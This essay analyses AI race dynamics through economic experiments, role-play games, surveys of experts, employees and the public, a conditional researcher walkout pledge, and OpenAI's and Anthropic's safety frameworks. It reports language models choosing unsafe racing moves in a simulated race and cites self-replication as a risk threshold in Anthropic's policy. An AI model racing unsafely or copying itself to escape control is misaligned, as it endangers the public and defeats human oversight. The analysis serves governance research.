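With a known threshold, the student's last chip costs €1 and saves €15, so the student gains by giving a full share as long as the others do. This is an assurance game, and the students only have to coordinate on an obvious target. With an uncertain threshold, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student. Together with the €0.05 return on every chip, the student gets back €0.20 for each €1 chip, and so gives only the ten cheap chips.

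If everyone stops there, the group has 100 chips and the loss is certain, so even the cheap chips aren't worth buying. The only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. Each player then loses €4, although each would make €10 if everyone gave everything. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, probably because even the smallest possible loss was large enough to justify contributing a full share. With a threshold of 150, a full share was worth contributing if the student expected to lose more than €5.25 otherwise, and the loss was always at least €10. For AI, this suggests that people who agree a catastrophe would be terrible may be able to cooperate without agreeing on how terrible. But some developers doubt that there would be a catastrophe at all, and the experiment did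 not include players with that doubt.

### How precise the threshold has to be

The same arithmetic predicts how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation fails. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip within that range cuts the expected loss by €15/*w*. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips.

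Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They recruited 300 more students to play with three new ranges and compared the results with those from two of the original versions.

| Threshold (chips) | Average pledge | Average contribution | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that removed the danger |
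|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

As the formula predicts, cooperation broke down when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that fell short of 155 chips still had a 30–80% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140–160 version, no group had any chance, because even the highest total was 139 chips, one below the lowest possible threshold. Pledges were almost the same in every version, so they were little help in predicting what people would do.

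Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised the average group's total from 77 to 117, but no group avoided the disaster. This suggests that measuring AI's dangers more precisely could increase effort, but not by enough. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

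The formula also gives a reason for optimism, because the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, cooperation could survive a range of 100 chips. Developers who expect crossing the threshold to cause human extinction have far more at stake, relative to what they would give up by waiting, than a student with €15 to lose. But Barrett and Dannenberg didn't vary the average loss, so we can't tell from their experiments whether people would respond this way.

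Governments could also avoid the uncertainty by setting a precise limit, such as a cap on computing power, but they would have to enforce it. The students feared the threshold because crossing it automatically cost them €15, whereas a company that crosses a legal limit loses nothing unless someone penalizes it. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly conclude that a climate treaty needs its own means of enforcement, such as trade restrictions, when the natural threshold is too uncertain to deter countries.

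In several ways, the students had an easier task than AI developers. They all had the same chips and faced the same loss, so a fair share was obvious, whereas a leading developer and one that is behind can argue for years about what is fair. Nobody could fake a contribution, because the computer counted the chips. A student who gave nothing saved a few euros at most, while a company that keeps training after others stop might take the whole market.

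Other differences made the students' task harder. They exchanged only numbers, played for real only once and couldn't respond if someone cheated, while companies deal with one another for years. Small stakes may also have made some students careless. We therefore can't infer much about AI from the exact point at which cooperation collapsed, but the reason it collapsed should still apply wherever each party's restraint makes only a small difference to the risk.

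### People and language models in an AI race

The chip game has a shared danger but no race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied almost the reverse in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 340 people online to play in pairs as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

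The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept its earnings.

Even when the chance of a setback can reach 90%, the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected score of about 99 points. But if both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only 6.8 points.

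Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version later, with players from a different mix of countries, so the 64% figure is only weak evidence that the maximum risk affects people's choices.

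The clearest pattern, from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the assurance game. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who had fallen behind took more risks mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

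Only the winner suffers the setback in this experiment, so it can't show how people race when a rival's recklessness could ruin them too, which is the situation AI developers say they fear. Knowing that everyone would share the loss might make people more careful, or it might convince them that their own caution was pointless.

Researchers have also had language models play this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The human participants chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The humans showed all eleven patterns of play identified in the study, while most of the models tended to repeat a few. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, which fitted none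 of the eleven in about half of its games.

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues found no such general effect when language models played in races of three to five players. The results depended on which language model was playing and on how the prompt described the company's executive.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Relabelling the two choices with neutral letters could also change how it played, even though the rules were the same. These results are some evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts, but they are a poor guide to what the people who run AI companies would do.

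### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises include much of what the laboratory games leave out, such as secrecy, unequal players and governments. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing one of them, Intelligence Rising, in 2017 and 2018. Three of its facilitators drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 for *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

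A typical game has 8 to 12 players, in teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Teams decide which AI research to fund and take up to two other actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and they can keep their choices secret. If a team deploys AI powerful enough to transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, the facilitator usually rolls dice to determine whether the AI is safe. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

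The same events tend to recur across games. Companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it in their own research. Teams spy on one another and steal research. The losing side often attacks the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

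That last result is striking because many of the players already knew and cared about AI risk. But the game rewards teams for winning and is nearly over when they decide, so they lose little by gambling, whereas real executives would have to live with the consequences.

In the rare games that ended well, states recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements with strict verification. Some teams paused before anyone reached the most advanced systems, which left time to check that the technology was safe. Negotiations that began only in the final turns usually failed. An advocate for safety emerged in almost every game, but that alone was rarely enough to produce a good ending.

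The facilitators also came to believe that a successful agreement must guarantee each country's autonomy, whoever develops the technology first. Otherwise, the country that is behind may see its rival's success as a threat to its existence and go to war to prevent it. An agreement that only sets the pace of development would not remove this fear.

The more the facilitators built these lessons into the game, the weaker the lessons are as evidence. They helped design the game, they decide what happens when players act, and they wrote the analysis. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games, relied on memory for the rest, and don't say how often most of the recurring events happened. The players also came mostly from groups already interested in AI risk.

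Some of the findings follow partly from the rules. For example, after teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it wants to cheat, explaining that cheating will be harder if the teams have put more work into verification. This rule helps explain why agreements with strong verification do better. The game is more informative about what players choose freely, such as how little work they put into verification before the final turns. Even when every team kept its agreement until the end, the facilitator typically still had to roll the dice to determine whether the AI was safe.

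## Surveys of experts, employees and the public

Most experts and most of the public say that AI needs more care, but the size of the majority depends heavily on whether the question specifies a measure, a trade-off or who would be in charge. Survey answers are more like the pledges than the contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, where students pledged almost the same amount in every version, however much they later contributed.

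### Experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI specialists. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The specialists rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Competitive dynamics", the risk that companies or states racing for advantage release unsafe systems, averaged 3.49, level with the risks from dangerous AI capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks.

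The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, so this figure is not comparable with estimates of human extinction.

They thought the chance would fall to about 7% if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts undefined, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured outside audits and another a cap on computing power. The experts therefore agree that such efforts would help, but the study can't show whether they would support the same policies.

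They were clearer about who should act. They considered developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most risks. But these ratings don't establish who should act first, so a developer can say it is waiting for a common rule, while a government can say it is waiting for the industry to show what works.

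Few pollsters ask AI researchers directly how fast AI should be developed. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. That is accurate, but it combines people who would want quite different rules. Only about 16 respondents supported the pause. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

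The same poll shows how hard it would be to agree on a trigger for slowing down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% of the researchers thought recursive self-improvement was already possible, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. If a rule took effect when self-improvement began, about a quarter of these researchers would presumably think it already applied.

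An earlier survey of AI researchers, covered by Tech Brew (2025), found that four in ten thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. The four in ten did not necessarily want a slowdown, since some may have been content with the present speed.

Larger surveys of researchers have mostly been about risk. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023.

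Because nine in ten people did not reply, the result could be wrong in either direction. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about catastrophe. The organisers also think staff at frontier developers were under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey sampled from.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers differed greatly from the usual focus on existential threats. A researcher can put the chance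 of extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still worry more about something else.

Interviews better reveal why people who share a fear disagree about the remedy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments once a system crossed them.

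One forecaster argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A researcher at a frontier developer thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant thought a line could be drawn so early that it blocks useful work, or too late to be of any use.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research, though only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Reporting burdens a company much less than stopping, but does not by itself slow anyone down. The researchers found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, so the sample may exaggerate how worried the field is. The split over red lines is more significant as a result, because it appeared even in a group where most people feared the technology.

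The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey of 111 national security specialists, run in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also from the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the risk limit they would set for pushing on to keep the American lead. But each specialist set a personal limit, so two people in that 61% could disagree about how much risk is too much.

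Few experts expect governments to settle the matter soon. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology.

### The public

Americans have wanted slower AI development for years. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow down and 8% to speed up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. More recent polls differ mainly in what they ask people to weigh against caution. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a question about speed alone, while Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers one that mentions China. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar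 Bill for AI Pause* reports support for a named bill, and Kommersant's *Politico* gives the American results of a poll that asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing.

| Sample and date | Cautious answer | Other answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast": 64% | "About right": 27%; "too slow": 8% | Los Angeles Times |
| 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% | Fox News |
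| Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence: 68% | Oppose it: 25% | Common Dreams |
| About 2,100 adults, September 2026 | Pause the development of advanced AI: 48% | Continue: 31% | Kommersant |

Tougher measures don't always get less support. The bill combines a pause with a permanent ban, yet it got 20 points more support than a pause alone did in a poll from the same month. The samples differ, but the choice people were given probably matters more. To choose a pause over continued development, people had to give up what the question called significant benefits, while those who supported the bill only had to approve of it.

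In a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September 2026, most people wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, so the public's position is close to supporting a slowdown on the condition that China joins it. A president could cite the poll to justify either a treaty with China or a race against it.

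The conflict is sharpest among Donald Trump's supporters. In the Public First poll for Politico that supplied Kommersant's figures, 44% of his 2024 voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* adds that nearly half of them thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries between 13 and 15 September. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. Dima (2026) reported in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that a large share of people in several of these countries would let their own country fall behind if that made AI safer. But this is a smaller sacrifice in Europe, which has few frontier developers and is already behind.

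All six countries are in Europe or North America, so the poll can't show whether people in China would accept a slowdown. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is years away, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, many people in China may see little reason to slow down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks matter and which remedies look promising. It predicts that their answers will be contradictory, with no clear majority, but that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

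Americans agree even less about who should be in charge. In the December Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, also offered scientific organisations as options. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and AI companies came fourth. The industry's narrow lead in the Fox News poll may therefore reflect the options offered more than trust in the companies.

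This problem doesn't show up when polls ask whether there should be more regulation. In March 2026, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done "too little". But 63% of voters in a poll from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. If those voters are typical of the people Quinnipiac polled, at least 37% of Americans want the government to regulate AI more but doubt it can do so properly.

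Respondents can also support several goals without ranking them. About eight in ten people in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. They rated each goal separately, so nobody had to say how much innovation they would give up for more control.

Some surveys do mention a drawback to caution, but usually a vague one. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Someone who accepts slower progress in general might still object to waiting longer for a medical treatment. People may also differ in what they think slowing down involves. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez notes that many who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT,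 whereas most proposals would leave existing models running and limit only the development of stronger ones.

Surveys can get more considered answers by explaining the choice first. In a questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland, respondents read background information and arguments for and against each policy before giving their opinion. This helps reduce confusion, but respondents can still support a pause without losing a salary or a contract when it begins.

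### Employees

People who work at frontier developers know more about the models and have more to lose from a slowdown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

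Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Doing so could satisfy someone who mainly fears misuse by the public, but it wouldn't stop a company from using a model to build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

These accounts show that people disagree but not how many are on each side. People choose whether to speak to reporters, and those who are worried have more reason to. Still, some employees have given severe warnings under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. One insider told Fortune (2026) that concern rises with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible"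 competitors.

Most researchers who worry about AI keep working on it, but their concern may still be sincere. If a researcher expects a less careful colleague or company to take over, quitting alone achieves little, as does holding back alone in an assurance game. Speaking out can also be risky. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for preparation, yet 267 of its first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

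### A conditional pledge to stop work

In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier developer made the same promise. The provisional list of developers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

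The process would start with a survey asking employees which version of the pledge they would sign and what would stop them. If enough people found some version acceptable, the organisers would build a secure website where employees signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would publish a running total for each company, identified only as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on, and would reveal the signatories' names only if every company's total reached N.

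This pledge removes one reason for staying silent, because nobody has to stop work until enough others have promised to. It also specifies when the stoppage begins and ends, which most proposals for a slowdown leave open. Work stops once enough people have signed and resumes at a set time.

Choosing N is the hard part. If it is 100, and 1,000 people sign at each of six companies but only 99 at the seventh, nothing happens. A lower number is easier to reach, but a large company might barely notice the absence of a few dozen people. The same N would also be a much larger share of the staff at a small developer than at a large one, so a percentage would probably work better.

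Chinese companies make the choice harder still. According to the post, their employees may face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. Leaving those companies out would make the condition easier to meet, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign because their Chinese rivals could keep working. One commenter estimated that, even among American companies, the less trusted developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need people from xAI to join.

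Signatories would also have to trust the website. The organisers would need to confirm that someone works at a company without alerting the employer, and according to the post, there may be no risk-free way to check a work email address. If the names leaked, people could lose their jobs before the stoppage began. Foreign researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

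Once the condition is met, the only pressure on signatories to keep their word is the publication of their names. Someone could sign and then stay at work while colleagues walk out. The pledge therefore does more to solve the problem of who moves first than to prevent cheating. As AI models take over more of the research, a walkout will slow development less. In the comments, the proposer agreed that the period in which researchers could have a major impact may be closing.

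The initial survey could still be more informative than an ordinary poll, because it asks people what they would personally do and on what terms. The post suggests that even a failed pledge would help the case for government action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But their reasons would matter. Researchers who refused because they feared for their visas might welcome a law that stopped everyone at once, while those who thought the danger was small would probably oppose it.

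## Company safety frameworks and the conditions written into them

AI companies face much the same choice as the researchers in that proposed walkout. They can promise to hold back regardless of what their rivals do, or only if their rivals hold back too. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several versions of their promises since 2018, and the later ones depend more on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

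OpenAI made the boldest promise in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without enough time for safety. It therefore pledged in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

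The idea makes sense in theory, since races with fewer rivals are safer in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, but the trigger was never usable. OpenAI would have had to estimate a rival's chance of success without seeing its research. Such forecasts are very unreliable, and the AI Impacts survey showed that rewording a question can shift even experts' dates by decades. OpenAI would also have had to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious. If it decided the rival was careless, it could keep racing, even though racing a careless rival is more dangerous. The two companies would negotiate terms only once AGI was close, so OpenAI would be deciding how much to give up when it had the most to lose.

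The Charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### A scheme for pausing together

A test result makes a better trigger than a guess about a rival's prospects. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposed a scheme with five steps:

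1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
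4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | What binds developers | Who decides when work resumes | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it |
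| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with a single auditor, which tests everyone's models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A law, with fines | A regulator | Legislators have to pass it first |

Alaga and Schuett thought a mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company. It could also pass on news of a failure without rivals having to deal with each other directly, which might ease concerns about competition law. They warned that if each company had its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

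They did not define how badly a model must perform to fail, or which other models count as similar. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That agreement depends on an undefined term, as it does in many of the polls above.

Developers have since adopted much of the scheme for their own models, but not the third step. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to stop work because a rival's model failed a test.

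### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its own scheme, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, about a week and a half before Alaga and Schuett's paper. Anthropic (2026) describes its central idea as an "if-then" commitment. If a model passes a capability threshold, the company must have stricter safeguards in place, and if they aren't ready, it stops until they are.

If a model became able, for example, to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. It called these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It described the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the risks better.

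An if-then commitment depends on what a model can do, so a company can make one without waiting for its rivals. People who disagree about the danger can also accept the same commitment. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help build weapons should expect no model to reach the threshold, and so should lose little by agreeing. If a model does reach it, the delay lasts only until the company has built the safeguard.

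Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly required it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both renewed the company's promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. None of these promises depended on what competitors did.

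The company kept adjusting the details, as the version history published by Anthropic shows.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would now prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automating AI research into two |
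| May 2025 | Exempted more kinds of insider from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise to hold back if safeguards were inadequate |
| April 2026 | Clarified that it remained free to pause, and gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews |

Anthropic called the May 2025 change minor, but the change made the security standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first applied ASL-3 to a model.

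### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. The first was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

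Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. In 2023 the company expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade them to act, but by 2026 their priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic thought some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which rated the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

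Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. An executive put it more bluntly to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that no such situation had yet arisen, so it was dropping its promise before ever having to stop because of it.

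Anthropic's argument that slowing down alone could do harm, by losing ground to less careful rivals, is weaker than it looks. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still lowers the overall risk somewhat. That model assumes all companies are equally careful, so losing ground could still do harm if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and one that is wrong will use the same argument to avoid slowing down.

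Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the promise. But he thinks that people had relied on the earlier commitments, and that dropping them has made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, told critics that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. These views are compatible, because a company can be right to abandon a bad promise even if doing so makes its next promise less believable.

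In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have promised instead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the safety community as a group Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

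### What Anthropic still promises

The policy now has two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help people make simpler biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both. For AI that could double the speed of AI progress, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of critical development work and publish what it finds, which might not be enough to meet the standard it recommends.

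Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors, and the two that could require a delay apply only to models that pass this AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
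- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the situation that most people worry about. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a model that can double the speed of AI progress, and only one of the rivals has a convincing safety case. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. When the race is this close, one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its obligation, however many others are willing to wait.

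If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and partly justifies continuing by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both its board and its oversight trust must approve the risk report. These rules make a dangerous decision more visible and somewhat harder to make, but they don't forbid it.

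The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the three promises don't cover. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed a model by six weeks in November, and it might well pause again. But its rivals can't base their plans on that, because Anthropic has left itself free to decide each time.

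### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version published in April 2025, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. A competitor clause then allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it can make the change only if it

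- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to changes in frontier AI development. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Rodriguez cites the clause as proof that companies have written competitive pressure into their own rules.

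The conditions limit how far developers can weaken their safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards only while they remained stronger than those of the careless company that triggered the clause. But that company's safeguards would then set the minimum for the whole industry.

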